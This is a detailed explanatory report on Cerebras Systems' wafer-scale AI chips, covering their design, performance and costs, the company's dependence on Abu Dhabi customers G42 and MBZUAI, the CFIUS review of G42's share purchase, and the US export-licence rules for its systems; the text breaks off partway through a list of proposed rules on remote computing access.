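# Cerebras Systems: wafer-sized AI chips, G42 and US national-security controls

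## The company and how its wafer-sized chip works

Cerebras Systems, of Sunnyvale, California, designs processors for artificial intelligence. It sells them inside complete machines and rents access to them through a cloud service. Its main product is the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), the largest chip on the market. Other chipmakers print dozens of chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cut them apart. Cerebras instead trims the wafer to a single square, 21.5 centimetres on a side, and runs it as one processor. The company grew first through orders from the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and then through a contract with OpenAI, and it listed on Nasdaq in May 2026.

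Cerebras's five founders are Andrew Feldman, Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker. Feldman ran SeaMicro, a maker of compact servers, until the chip company AMD bought it in 2012, and Lie designed hardware there. Feldman told Investment Reports (2025) that the team came back together in 2015 with two goals, to build something important and to do it together. They incorporated Cerebras in April 2016. Cerebras says in its May 2026 share prospectus that the founders bet on making the chip as big as possible because AI work consists largely of moving data, and data moves thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips.

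Feldman says the research needed to make that work cost about half a billion dollars. Cerebras shipped its first systems in 2020 and the second generation in 2022, and the founders admit that they struggled to find buyers. The early exceptions were in supercomputing and the life sciences. Sandia National Laboratories and the drug maker GSK trained models on Cerebras hardware, and Cerebras says GSK's models of gene regulation trained ten times faster than on graphics processing units (GPUs). GPUs, mostly made by Nvidia, do most of the world's AI computing. Wider interest in an alternative to them came only after ChatGPT's release.

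Training builds a model from data by adjusting its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers, in two stages called prefill and decode. In prefill, the machine reads the prompt and can process all its tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. Decode is slower because each token depends on the ones before it, so the machine can't generate them all at once. Cerebras has its advantage in the decode stage.

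### From a wafer to one processor

A chip factory prints circuits on a wafer one rectangle at a time, and its equipment limits each rectangle to 858 square millimetres. The largest known chip before Cerebras measured about 840. Blank strips called scribe lines separate the rectangles, and a saw normally cuts the wafer into chips along them. Cerebras has its manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, lay wires across these strips. In *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) describe the resulting chip as a grid of 12 by 7 identical blocks. Because the blocks are identical, each block's east-edge wires line up with the west-edge wires of the next. This lets a single mesh run across all 84 blocks, as it already did on the first wafer, covered in WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine*.

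The current chip, WSE-3, has 900,000 working cores on this mesh, each one a tiny processor. Each core has 48 kilobytes of its own memory and exchanges messages only with its four immediate neighbours, according to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026), so data crosses the wafer in many short hops. The cores' memory adds up to the 44 gigabytes that Cerebras quotes for the whole chip. This memory is SRAM, which is the fastest kind but bulky, and it takes up about half of the silicon.

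Every wafer comes out of the factory with flaws. A maker of small chips can discard the bad ones, but Cerebras makes only one chip per wafer, so that chip has to work despite its flaws. When a core fails, the wiring around it reroutes messages and a spare core takes over. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) estimates that, at about one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, a WSE-3 would have some 46 defects. Each would disable a core of 0.05 square millimetres, for a total loss of a little over 2 square millimetres. On a wafer of 72 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, some 59 defects would each disable a core of about 6 square millimetres, for a total loss of 361 square millimetres.

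That comparison is a simplification, as Cerebras concedes, because much of a chip's area is not cores and defects can cluster. Cerebras also switches off 70,000 of the wafer's 970,000 physical cores, far more than 46, so the spares must be covering for much more than isolated flaws. Still, the method works, and Xie and colleagues put the share of usable wafers near 100 percent. It adds cost, because Cerebras orders a custom set of masks (the stencils for printing circuits) for each batch to wire around its defects.

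The wafer draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly one volt, or about 25,000 amperes. Cerebras supplies the current from behind the circuit board through 84 converters, one for each block. Heat leaves through the wafer's other face, where liquid runs through fine channels in a copper plate. Silicon and circuit board expand at different rates as they warm up, and over 21.5 centimetres the mismatch is enough to crack a conventional package. Cerebras therefore joins the wafer to the board with a flexible connector, and the polished copper plate presses against the silicon but can slide. The complete machine built around one WSE-3 is called the CS-3.

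Cerebras has made three generations of the chip. The nanometre figure in the table is the name of TSMC's manufacturing process, and a smaller figure means a newer process. *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* gives the bandwidth figures for the first two generations.

| Chip | Process | Working cores | On-chip memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 16 nm | 400,000 | 18 GB | 9 petabytes/s |
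| WSE-2 | 7 nm | 850,000 | 40 GB | 20 petabytes/s |
| WSE-3 | 5 nm | 900,000 | 44 GB | 21 petabytes/s |

The latest increase in memory was small because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking from one manufacturing process to the next. The CS-4, which Cerebras unveiled in August 2026, uses the same WSE-3 design at twice the clock speed and still has 44 gigabytes of memory per wafer.

### Why bandwidth matters, and why 2,625 becomes 15

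A model with 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. That is 3.2 wafers' worth of memory, so the model needs at least four wafers, the number Cerebras uses.

To write one token, the machine has to read all of the weights. Nvidia's B200, a package of two chips with high-bandwidth memory beside them, can hold the whole model and read 8 terabytes per second. Dividing bandwidth by model size gives a ceiling on the speed for one user:

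- B200 package: 8,000 GB/s ÷ 140 GB ≈ 57 tokens per second
- Wafers: 21,000,000 GB/s ÷ 140 GB = 150,000 tokens per second

The four wafers take turns, each reading its own quarter of the model, so their bandwidths do not add together for a single user. The ratio between the two ceilings is 2,625, the same as the memory-bandwidth advantage Cerebras advertises. But the company advertises a speed advantage of only "up to 15 times", so most of the bandwidth advantage does not appear in the advertised speed.

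GPU operators can split every layer of a model among several packages, say eight, which read their shares simultaneously. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, which raises the ceiling to about 457 tokens per second.

The larger part is that the wafers run far below 150,000 tokens per second. Reading the weights takes only about 7 microseconds (millionths of a second) per token, so arithmetic and transfers between wafers become the bottlenecks. Each token requires a multiplication and an addition for every weight, or 140 billion operations. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) for WSE-3, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this figure is for sparse arithmetic, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Xie and colleagues calculate the ordinary, dense rate at one-eighth of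 that, about 15.6 petaflops. At this rate the arithmetic takes 9 microseconds per token, which lowers the ceiling to about 110,000 tokens per second. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that passing results from one wafer to the next takes about 5 microseconds on the CS-3. With four such transfers per token, including the one back to the first wafer, the ceiling falls to around 35,000.

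Cerebras reports a speed of 2,457 tokens per second for this model, or about 407 microseconds per token. Reading the weights takes less than 2 percent of that time, so more bandwidth alone would help very little. Most of the rest presumably goes on the mesh, because the model's 80 layers have to run in order and each needs results from cores all over its part of the wafer, delivered neighbour by neighbour. The claims for the CS-4 also show a much larger advantage in bandwidth than in speed, with about 2,000 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU but answers up to 30 times faster.

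The figure of 15 comes from one comparison. On April 14, 2026, Cerebras measured its own speed at 2,457 tokens per second on Llama 3.3 70B with a 10,000-token prompt, and compared it with the 164 that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured for the fastest of four rival cloud services. In the same set of charts, the lead was less than four times on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, where Cerebras reached 1,735 tokens per second and the fastest of the four rivals reached 458.

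### Independent measurements

Artificial Analysis has also timed Cerebras's service. The first result below comes from a May 2025 Cerebras press release quoting the firm, the second from Artificial Analysis's *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, and the third from a secondhand account in Miller (2026), *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark*.

| Model | Date | Cerebras, tokens/s | Comparison, tokens/s | Ratio |
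|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | May 2025 | 2,522 | 1,038 (server with eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs) | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low reasoning effort | undated (model released August 2025) | 1,652 | 681 (Eigen AI, the next-fastest host) | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | 981 | about 146 (fastest GPU cloud) | 6.7 |

Cerebras was the fastest each time, but its margin depends heavily on the system it is compared with. It was a little over twice as fast as a GPU system that Nvidia had tuned for speed. The margin can be much larger against ordinary cloud services, which mostly set up their GPUs to serve many customers cheaply. Cerebras's own announcements tend to give high figures. *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (insideHPC, 2025) relayed the speed the company advertised for gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. The independent figure in the table is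 55 percent of that, although the test conditions may have differed.

Cerebras still leads when speed is measured by the time taken to complete a whole task. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* tested gpt-oss-120B at high reasoning effort, where the model writes a long chain of working before it answers. Cerebras took 0.9 minutes per benchmark task, compared with 3.0 for SambaNova and 3.7 for Groq, two other makers of specialised AI chips, and 3.8 for Microsoft's Azure. Cerebras was not among the five cheapest hosts.

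Academic research also found that Cerebras's chip runs language models much faster than GPUs. *WaferLLM* (2025) reports that the older WSE-2 achieved up to 38.6 times the throughput of Nvidia's A100 GPU running vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, but at most 1.7 times the energy efficiency. Cerebras presents low power use as one of the main benefits of keeping data on the chip. Moving a bit of data across the wafer may well take far less energy than sending it between GPUs, but these results suggest that the saving for the whole system is modest.

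In the same experiments, performance depended heavily on software. The researchers adapted two existing compilers to the wafer, but these treated its scattered memory as a shared pool or its cores as directly connected, and their code ran orders of magnitude slower than a program written for the mesh. Most customers don't have to program the mesh themselves. They write a model in PyTorch, the standard open-source framework, and Cerebras's compiler assigns the work to cores. They also don't need CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, or code for splitting a model among many GPUs.

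### Training models that do not fit

Training needs even more memory than inference, because the machine has to store both the weights and the running statistics it uses to adjust them. Cerebras therefore keeps the weights off the wafer, in an external store called MemoryX. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this method, which is called weight streaming. MemoryX sends the wafer the weights of one layer, the wafer runs a large batch of training text through that layer, and then the next layer's weights arrive. The wafer then goes back through the layers, calculates how each weight should change, and sends the corrections to MemoryX, which applies them. When several machines train one model, a network called SwarmX copies the weights to all of them and adds up the corrections they send back, so each machine can run the same model on a different portion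 of the text.

The external memory store can grow without any change to the wafer. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) contrasts this with GPUs, where memory comes attached to each chip. The largest store holds 1.2 petabytes, enough for models of up to 24 trillion parameters.

Streaming weights onto the wafer is too slow for inference because a CS-3 can move only about 150 gigabytes per second on and off the wafer. That rate is tolerable in training, where each layer's weights are used for many thousands of tokens before the next layer has to arrive. In decode, a single user needs every weight again for every token, and streaming 140 gigabytes through that link would take almost a second per token, more than fifty times slower than the single B200.

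Cerebras first showed weight streaming at scale on Andromeda, a cluster of 16 CS-2 machines switched on in November 2022. In March 2023 it released Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven open models trained on Andromeda, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. Training them showed that the method could produce language models from scratch on many wafers, but did not test it at the much larger sizes Cerebras had promoted it for. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. G42 later funded bigger machines, the Condor Galaxy supercomputers.

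### The limits of the design

The chip's most serious limit is memory. WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes, which is a lot for SRAM, but a current Nvidia GPU package has 288 gigabytes of slower memory. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) explains how the company works around this limit, using the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1.5 terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes for each of its 93 layers. Twenty-four of the layers get a wafer each and the other 69 share wafers in pairs, for 59 wafers in total. The wafers work like an assembly line, with each one keeping its own weights and passing only small intermediate results to the next. To keep all 59 busy, the operator must have many requests in progress at once.

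Each of those requests also takes up memory. As a model works, it stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written in the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. In Chieng's example, each of the 24 single-layer wafers has about 28 gigabytes free for this cache, which limits the number of simultaneous requests. Long prompts fill that space quickly. Xie and colleagues collected some 432,000 requests from AI coding tools and found a median length of about 96,000 tokens, while Cerebras's public service limited requests to around 128,000. They estimate that running the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro with prompts of up to a million tokens takes at least about 20 Cerebras systems, and about 40 for 256 simultaneous requests, at a cost of more than $20 million. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* argues more generally that Cerebras stops making much sense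 at its price once a model or its cache outgrows the on-chip memory.

The 150-gigabyte-per-second link off the wafer limits the obvious solution, connecting more wafers, because it has one-sixth of the bandwidth a single Blackwell GPU has for communicating with other GPUs. The link is also hard to widen because the manufacturing process requires all 84 blocks on the wafer to be identical. Any extra circuits for outside connections would have to go into every block, including those in the middle, where they would take up space and connect to nothing. Cerebras is working on bonding a second wafer on top, with optical connections or more memory. In the meantime, it plans to use other companies' chips for prefill and its own for decode.

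Silicon is a small part of the CS-3's cost. Xie and colleagues estimate that a TSMC wafer costs around $20,000, while the parts for a CS-3 and its companion memory server cost about $450,000, because the masks, power converters and cooling are all custom work. The CS-3 also costs more to run. It needs cooling water at about 21°C, where Nvidia's comparable racks can use water at up to 45°C, so Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma City has a large chiller plant. GPUs spread their costs over more customers because they can serve a whole batch of users each time they read the model's weights. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings*, a single B200 handles 44,489 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120B while giving each user 50. Cerebras charges extra for speed, so GPUs are usually the better buy for customers who don't need it.

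TSMC is the only manufacturer of the Wafer-Scale Engine. The two companies developed the manufacturing process, including the wiring across the scribe lines, for TSMC's production lines, so moving production to another factory would be slow and expensive. Cerebras buys nearly all of its components and manufacturing through individual purchase orders, and it warned investors in its prospectus that its suppliers have made no commitments on capacity or volume.

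## G42 as customer and investor, and the national-security review

Until its contract with OpenAI, Cerebras depended on buyers in Abu Dhabi almost as heavily as it depends on TSMC, which makes all its wafers. The first buyer was Group 42 Holding (G42), an AI and cloud computing company founded in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of the country's president. G42 bought supercomputers from Cerebras, paid for much of the work in advance, and in 2024 agreed to buy a large block of shares. The share purchase led to a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which delayed Cerebras's first attempt to go public.

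### Condor Galaxy and Jais

In July 2023 Cerebras and G42 announced Condor Galaxy, a network of nine supercomputers that they planned to finish by the end of 2024. Together the nine would reach 36 exaflops (quintillions of operations per second). By March 2024 Cerebras had finished two and started a third.

| Machine | Location | Hardware | Advertised speed | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
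| Condor Galaxy 1 | Santa Clara, California | 64 CS-2 | 4 exaflops | finished |
| Condor Galaxy 2 | Stockton, California | 64 CS-2 | 4 exaflops | finished |
| Condor Galaxy 3 | Dallas, Texas | 64 CS-3 | 8 exaflops | under construction, due in the second quarter |

The figure for Condor Galaxy 3 uses the WSE-3's advertised sparse rate. At the dense rate, the machine would reach about 1 exaflop. The three machines total 16 of the planned 36 exaflops. A year later, Cerebras was still building data centres for G42, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025).

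G42 paid about $100 million for the first machine. It owns the hardware, while Cerebras leases the data centre space, runs the machines and sells spare capacity to other customers through its cloud. Keeping the machines in the United States let G42 use them without Cerebras exporting any hardware.

The best-known product of Condor Galaxy is Jais, an open language model for Arabic and English. G42's research unit Inception built it with Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, and released it in August 2023. Arabic text is scarce online, so the developers mixed it with English and computer code. Arabic made up about 116 billion of the 395 billion training tokens. The first version had 13 billion parameters, the same as the largest Cerebras-GPT model. Microsoft later offered Jais on its Azure cloud.

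### How much of the revenue came from Abu Dhabi

In May 2024 G42 committed to buy about $1.43 billion of machines and services, roughly 18 times Cerebras's 2023 revenue. Cerebras acknowledged in the *Prospectus Summary* of the listing documents it filed that September that one primary customer supported a substantial portion of its business. The dollar amounts in brackets below are calculated from the percentages.

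| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | 87% ($119 million) | not stated | at least 87% |
| All of 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% ($247 million) | under 10% | at least 85% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% ($122 million) | 62% ($316 million) | 86% |

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell sharply in 2025, while MBZUAI's rose. Cerebras says in its 2026 prospectus that the two are related parties, which in accounting means that one can control or strongly influence the other, or that a third party can do so to both. Together they provided about the same share of revenue in both years. Their combined share may have fallen by a few points, depending on MBZUAI's 2024 share, which could have been anything up to 10 percent, but revenue from Abu Dhabi grew by well over half.

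In 2024 Cerebras billed 97 percent of its revenue, including nearly all of G42's purchases, to addresses in the United States. In 2025 it billed 63 percent to Europe, the Middle East and Africa, mostly because MBZUAI bought hardware for its own premises.

Cerebras also relied on these customers for cash. G42 accounted for 91 percent of what customers owed Cerebras at the end of 2024, and MBZUAI for 78 percent a year later. Cerebras's operations brought in $452 million of cash in 2024 despite an operating loss of $101 million, presumably mostly because customers paid deposits in advance. It could spend some of that money only on those customers' orders.

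After the CFIUS review, Cerebras and G42 ended the May 2024 commercial agreement, under which G42 had committed to spend $1.43 billion. Cerebras's revenue from G42 and MBZUAI in 2024 and 2025 came to about $685 million, less than half of that commitment.

### The share purchase that brought in CFIUS

Also in May 2024, G42 agreed to buy 22,851,296 Cerebras shares at $14.66 each, for a total of $335 million. The shares originally carried voting rights. CP24 put the resulting stake at more than 5 percent, but the share counts in the 2026 prospectus suggest it was much larger. G42's new shares would have made up about 14 percent of the total when added to the shares outstanding at the end of 2024.

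The agreement also let G42 buy additional shares at 17.5 percent below market value if it purchased another $500 million to $5 billion of products and services. G42, Cerebras's dominant customer, could therefore have become one of its largest owners by placing more orders.

The US Treasury leads CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investments for national-security risks. Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can open a case without one. It has 45 days for an initial review and can take another 45 for an investigation. It can then approve the deal, require changes or send it to the president, who alone can block it. Approval gives the parties a "safe harbour", meaning CFIUS will not normally reopen the case.

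Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024) explains that CFIUS can review even small stakes that don't give the investor control, if the business handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The stake must also give the investor a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions other than by voting its shares. Cerebras presumably counts as a critical-technology business, since its machines fall under US export controls.

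Cerebras and G42 filed a joint voluntary notice in July 2024.

### The evidence on G42 and China

By then G42 had been under scrutiny in Washington for months. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials feared G42 could pass American technology to China. It also described G42's work with Chinese companies including Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker under US sanctions. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42. He wrote that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was linked to a network of companies that supported China's military and its human rights abuses.

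G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military but did not dispute having done business with Chinese companies. It had already begun to withdraw from that business. Xiao said in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and in early 2024 its investment fund sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. NBC Miami reported that Gallagher welcomed the reduced exposure.

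Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. CP24 reports that G42 had to cut off Huawei and sign a national-security agreement with the US government for the deal to go ahead. Some members of Congress still had doubts. In July 2024, the month of the Cerebras notice, the Republican committee chairmen Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the Microsoft partnership went further.

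The evidence for the business ties is strong, because G42 took steps to end them. The more serious claim, that G42 served as a channel to the Chinese military, rested on intelligence and corporate links that outsiders could not fully check. The public accusations concerned G42's other relationships, not its use of Cerebras's machines. But CFIUS assesses what an investor could do in future, so G42's record of close work with Huawei was enough to make the review sensitive.

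Cerebras responded mainly by changing the terms of the investment. G42 declined to discuss the review, but told Reuters that its progress in the United States and Europe reflected growing confidence in its role.

### From the 2024 filing to the end of the review

In September 2024 the companies replaced the shares G42 was to buy with non-voting shares that otherwise had the same rights. They argued that this put the purchase outside the committee's authority and asked to withdraw their notice. The request was still pending when Cerebras made its listing plans public at the end of the month.

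Their argument was reasonable but incomplete. Giving up votes makes control less likely, but according to Mayer Brown, CFIUS can still review an investor without votes who has access to technical information or influence over decisions. G42 also had other possible sources of influence, since it was Cerebras's main customer, with a large purchase commitment and a research partnership. CFIUS granted the request six months later.

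Politics added to the delay. CP24 reported that the purchase had seemed close to approval in late 2024. Five unnamed sources said Cerebras's executives hoped the new Trump administration would approve it, but by March 2025 the administration had not filled the Treasury post that oversees CFIUS. The existing staff had the authority to approve the deal, but lawyers who handle such cases told Reuters that G42's history with Huawei made doing so politically risky. Cerebras risked having to sell shares to the public without knowing whether one of its largest investments would go ahead.

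The 2026 prospectus shows that ending the review required more than removing G42's voting rights. In early 2025 Cerebras and G42 agreed in principle to remove G42 from the existing share agreement and to write a new one for non-voting shares if the purchase went ahead. They also agreed to drop the pricing and volume commitments from their commercial agreement. Cerebras says CFIUS allowed the withdrawal on March 27, 2025 on the basis of these assurances. The commercial terms suggest that the committee was also concerned about G42's influence as a customer, but CFIUS keeps its reasoning confidential.

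On March 31 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

### Did CFIUS clear the stake?

Many reports described the outcome as an approval. AGBI, a Gulf business news site, wrote that Cerebras had passed a US security check. EnterpriseAM's headline was *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, but its article explained that non-voting shares made clearance unnecessary.

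CFIUS let the companies withdraw their notice and never formally approved the purchase, so "cleared" is misleading. A withdrawal does not carry the safe harbour of a completed review. Cerebras's wording was more careful, since a company can resolve open issues without getting an approval. The announcement still helped Cerebras in practice, because the committee was no longer an obstacle.

G42 never bought the shares. The old agreement let either side leave if the purchase had not closed by April 15, 2025, 19 days after the withdrawal. That date passed without a new agreement, and in the third quarter Cerebras formally removed G42 from the old agreement and cancelled its option to buy more shares.

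### Why Cerebras withdrew its filing

Cerebras instead raised money privately, selling $1.1 billion of shares at $36.23 each in September and October 2025. Funds run by Fidelity bought $700 million of them. The round valued the company at $8.1 billion. At the same share price, the shares G42 had agreed to buy for $335 million would have been worth about $828 million.

On October 3, days after announcing the round, Cerebras withdrew its IPO filing. In its request, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025), the company said only that it did not intend to conduct the offering "at this time". The withdrawal was puzzling because chief executive Andrew Feldman had just said the new money would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025).

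Feldman soon admitted that not explaining the decision had been a mistake. In a LinkedIn post reported by Newsio, he wrote that the business had improved and that Cerebras wanted to file again with updated financial results and a new account of its strategy.

Feldman's explanation for the withdrawal fits the facts better than the CFIUS review, which some accounts blame but which had ended six months earlier. Cerebras had not updated the prospectus since September 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025), so its latest figures were more than a year old. The prospectus also described a share purchase by G42 that was no longer going to happen. The private round had raised more than the roughly $800 million that Renaissance Capital expected from the listing, so Cerebras had enough money to wait. The review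 probably contributed indirectly, since it was a major reason the documents had gone unused for so long.

### The shares G42 received later

In December 2025, press reports about a new listing plan noted that G42 was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors. But that same month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price, for 1,857,516 non-voting shares at one cent each. G42 used it in full in January 2026. In April, Cerebras gave G42 a second warrant, for 1,655,975 shares on the same terms, and G42 used it immediately.

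G42 therefore paid about $35,000 for some 3.5 million shares. At the May 2026 offering price of $185, they were worth about $650 million and made up roughly 1.6 percent of the company. Cerebras valued the first warrant at $152.4 million and treats it as a customer discount, so it will subtract that amount from its reported revenue over several years. G42 was a shareholder again by the time Cerebras listed, but its stake was far smaller than the original plan, which would have given it about 14 percent, with voting rights.

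Cerebras has another link to Abu Dhabi through funds run by the investment firm Alpha Wave, which together owned 6.4 percent of the company before the listing. Alpha Wave and Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, jointly own the general partner (the company that manages the fund) of the largest one. Lunate's majority owner is Chimera, part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business group. The prospectus lists Alpha Wave separately from G42, so this link does not make its stake a G42 holding, but Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, has an interest in both G42 and the fund's general partner.

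### How the failed purchase produced a profit

The agreement with G42 also distorted Cerebras's reported results for two years. It obliged Cerebras to sell shares at $14.66 each, whatever they were worth when the purchase closed. By the end of 2024 Cerebras valued the shares at $30.56, a difference of $15.90 on each of 22,851,296 shares, or $363.3 million. Accounting rules required Cerebras to record that sum as a liability and the increase in that liability as a loss, although no cash had changed hands. A similar agreement with another investor, which completed its purchase in September 2024, added $37.9 million, for a total loss of $401.3 million.

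When the G42 purchase lapsed in April 2025, the liability disappeared and Cerebras recorded the same $363.3 million as a gain.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$101.4 million | −$145.9 million |
| Effect of the share agreements | −$401.3 million | +$363.3 million |
| Reported net result | −$481.6 million | +$237.8 million |
| Net result without the share agreements | −$80.3 million | −$125.5 million |
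| Cerebras's adjusted net result | −$21.8 million | −$75.7 million |

Cerebras's reported results went from a heavy loss to a large profit, while its operating losses grew. Its adjusted measure excludes the effect of the share agreements, but it also excludes the cost of paying employees in shares, which was $49.8 million in 2025. With that cost included, the 2025 loss was $125.5 million.

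## Export licences for shipping Cerebras systems to the Gulf

The CFIUS review, which ended in March 2025, dealt with who could own shares in Cerebras and gave the company no right to ship anything to Abu Dhabi. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants licences. It considers where a machine is going, who will use it and for what.

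Export licences mattered little while G42's Condor Galaxy machines stayed in the United States, but they became essential in 2025, when MBZUAI bought hardware for its own premises.

### The October 2023 rule and Cerebras's licences

US export rules sort countries into groups. In October 2023 BIS announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips, and machines containing them, to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule covered the UAE because it was in D:4, the group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Group D:5 consists of countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The rule also covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever they take delivery, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid it by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

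An applicant has to identify the goods, the recipient, the users and the intended use, and satisfy BIS that the machines won't end up elsewhere. BIS can refuse a licence, limit its quantity or duration, or attach conditions. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that the process is slow and its outcome uncertain, and that customers may turn to suppliers who can get licences more easily.

Cerebras received licences to send CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 systems to G42 and MBZUAI in the UAE. The licences require both Cerebras and the customer to do "rigorous" security and compliance work to prevent misuse and diversion (the transfer of machines to someone BIS has not approved). If either side breaks the conditions, BIS can revoke the licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines. Cerebras could then be left with expensive hardware it can't deliver, even if the customer was at fault. It could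 also face fines, criminal penalties or the loss of its right to export.

### Measuring a wafer against the thresholds

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their "total processing performance" (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The operation rate is multiplied by the number of bits, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. BIS also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

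Under the October 2023 rule, a chip belongs in the stricter of two categories if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The second test covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful machine. The less strict category covers chips somewhat below these limits. In July 2026, BIS changed who needs a licence but kept the same thresholds.

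The calculation requires the dense speed, but the 125 petaflops Cerebras advertises for WSE-3 is a sparse peak. According to xpu.pub (2024), it is a 16-bit rate with a tenfold allowance for sparsity, which implies a dense speed of 12.5 petaflops. An estimate based on the previous chip is 15 petaflops, because Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives 7.5 for WSE-2 and Cerebras (2024) announced WSE-3 as twice as fast. Xie and colleagues calculated 15.6.

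The area is easier to establish. Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage* gives 46,225 square millimetres.

| Basis for the speed of WSE-3 | Petaflops at 16 bits | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised sparse peak | 125 | 2,000,000 | 43.3 |
| Calculation by Xie and colleagues | 15.6 | 250,000 | 5.4 |
| Twice the speed of WSE-2 | 15 | 240,000 | 5.2 |
| One-tenth of the advertised peak | 12.5 | 200,000 | 4.3 |

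A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to require a licence, and even the lowest estimate for the WSE-3 is more than 40 times that. The sparse figure puts the wafer's density far above the 5.92 threshold, while all three dense estimates put it below. The CS-4 exceeds both thresholds. SemiAnalysis reports that its doubled clock speed also doubles its peak speed, giving it a TPP of 400,000 to 500,000 and a density of roughly 9 to 11.

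A limit on the number of chips would count a wafer and a GPU equally, even though one wafer has the TPP of roughly 13 to 16 Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Cutting a WSE-3 into its 84 blocks would put each block in the lower category, with a TPP of about 2,400 to 3,000, without changing the total amount of computing hardware.

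TPP does not account for memory bandwidth, where Cerebras claims a 7,000-fold advantage over the H100. It is therefore a reasonable guide to how much arithmetic a wafer can do in training, but a poor guide to how fast it can respond to a user.

### Using a machine without exporting it

Under these rules, an export is a shipment or transmission of a controlled item out of the United States. When an engineer in Abu Dhabi logs in to Condor Galaxy 1 in Santa Clara, data and results cross the border but the wafers stay in California, so Cerebras needs no hardware export licence for this remote access. Other restrictions can still apply, for example if Cerebras sends the customer controlled software or knowingly supports a foreign weapons programme.

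This arrangement reduces some risks. Nobody in Abu Dhabi can remove a machine from a Californian data centre, and Cerebras, which runs the Condor Galaxy machines, can cut off a customer's access. But the customer still gets the computing power and can use it in Santa Clara to train models as capable as those it could train in Abu Dhabi.

Two proposals would change how Washington treats remote use, and Cerebras told investors that it was following both:

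- The cloud-customer rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would make US providers of rented computing verify who their foreign customers are. Some would also have to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Cerebras would have more paperwork, and might lose some customers, but could go on serving Abu Dhabi.
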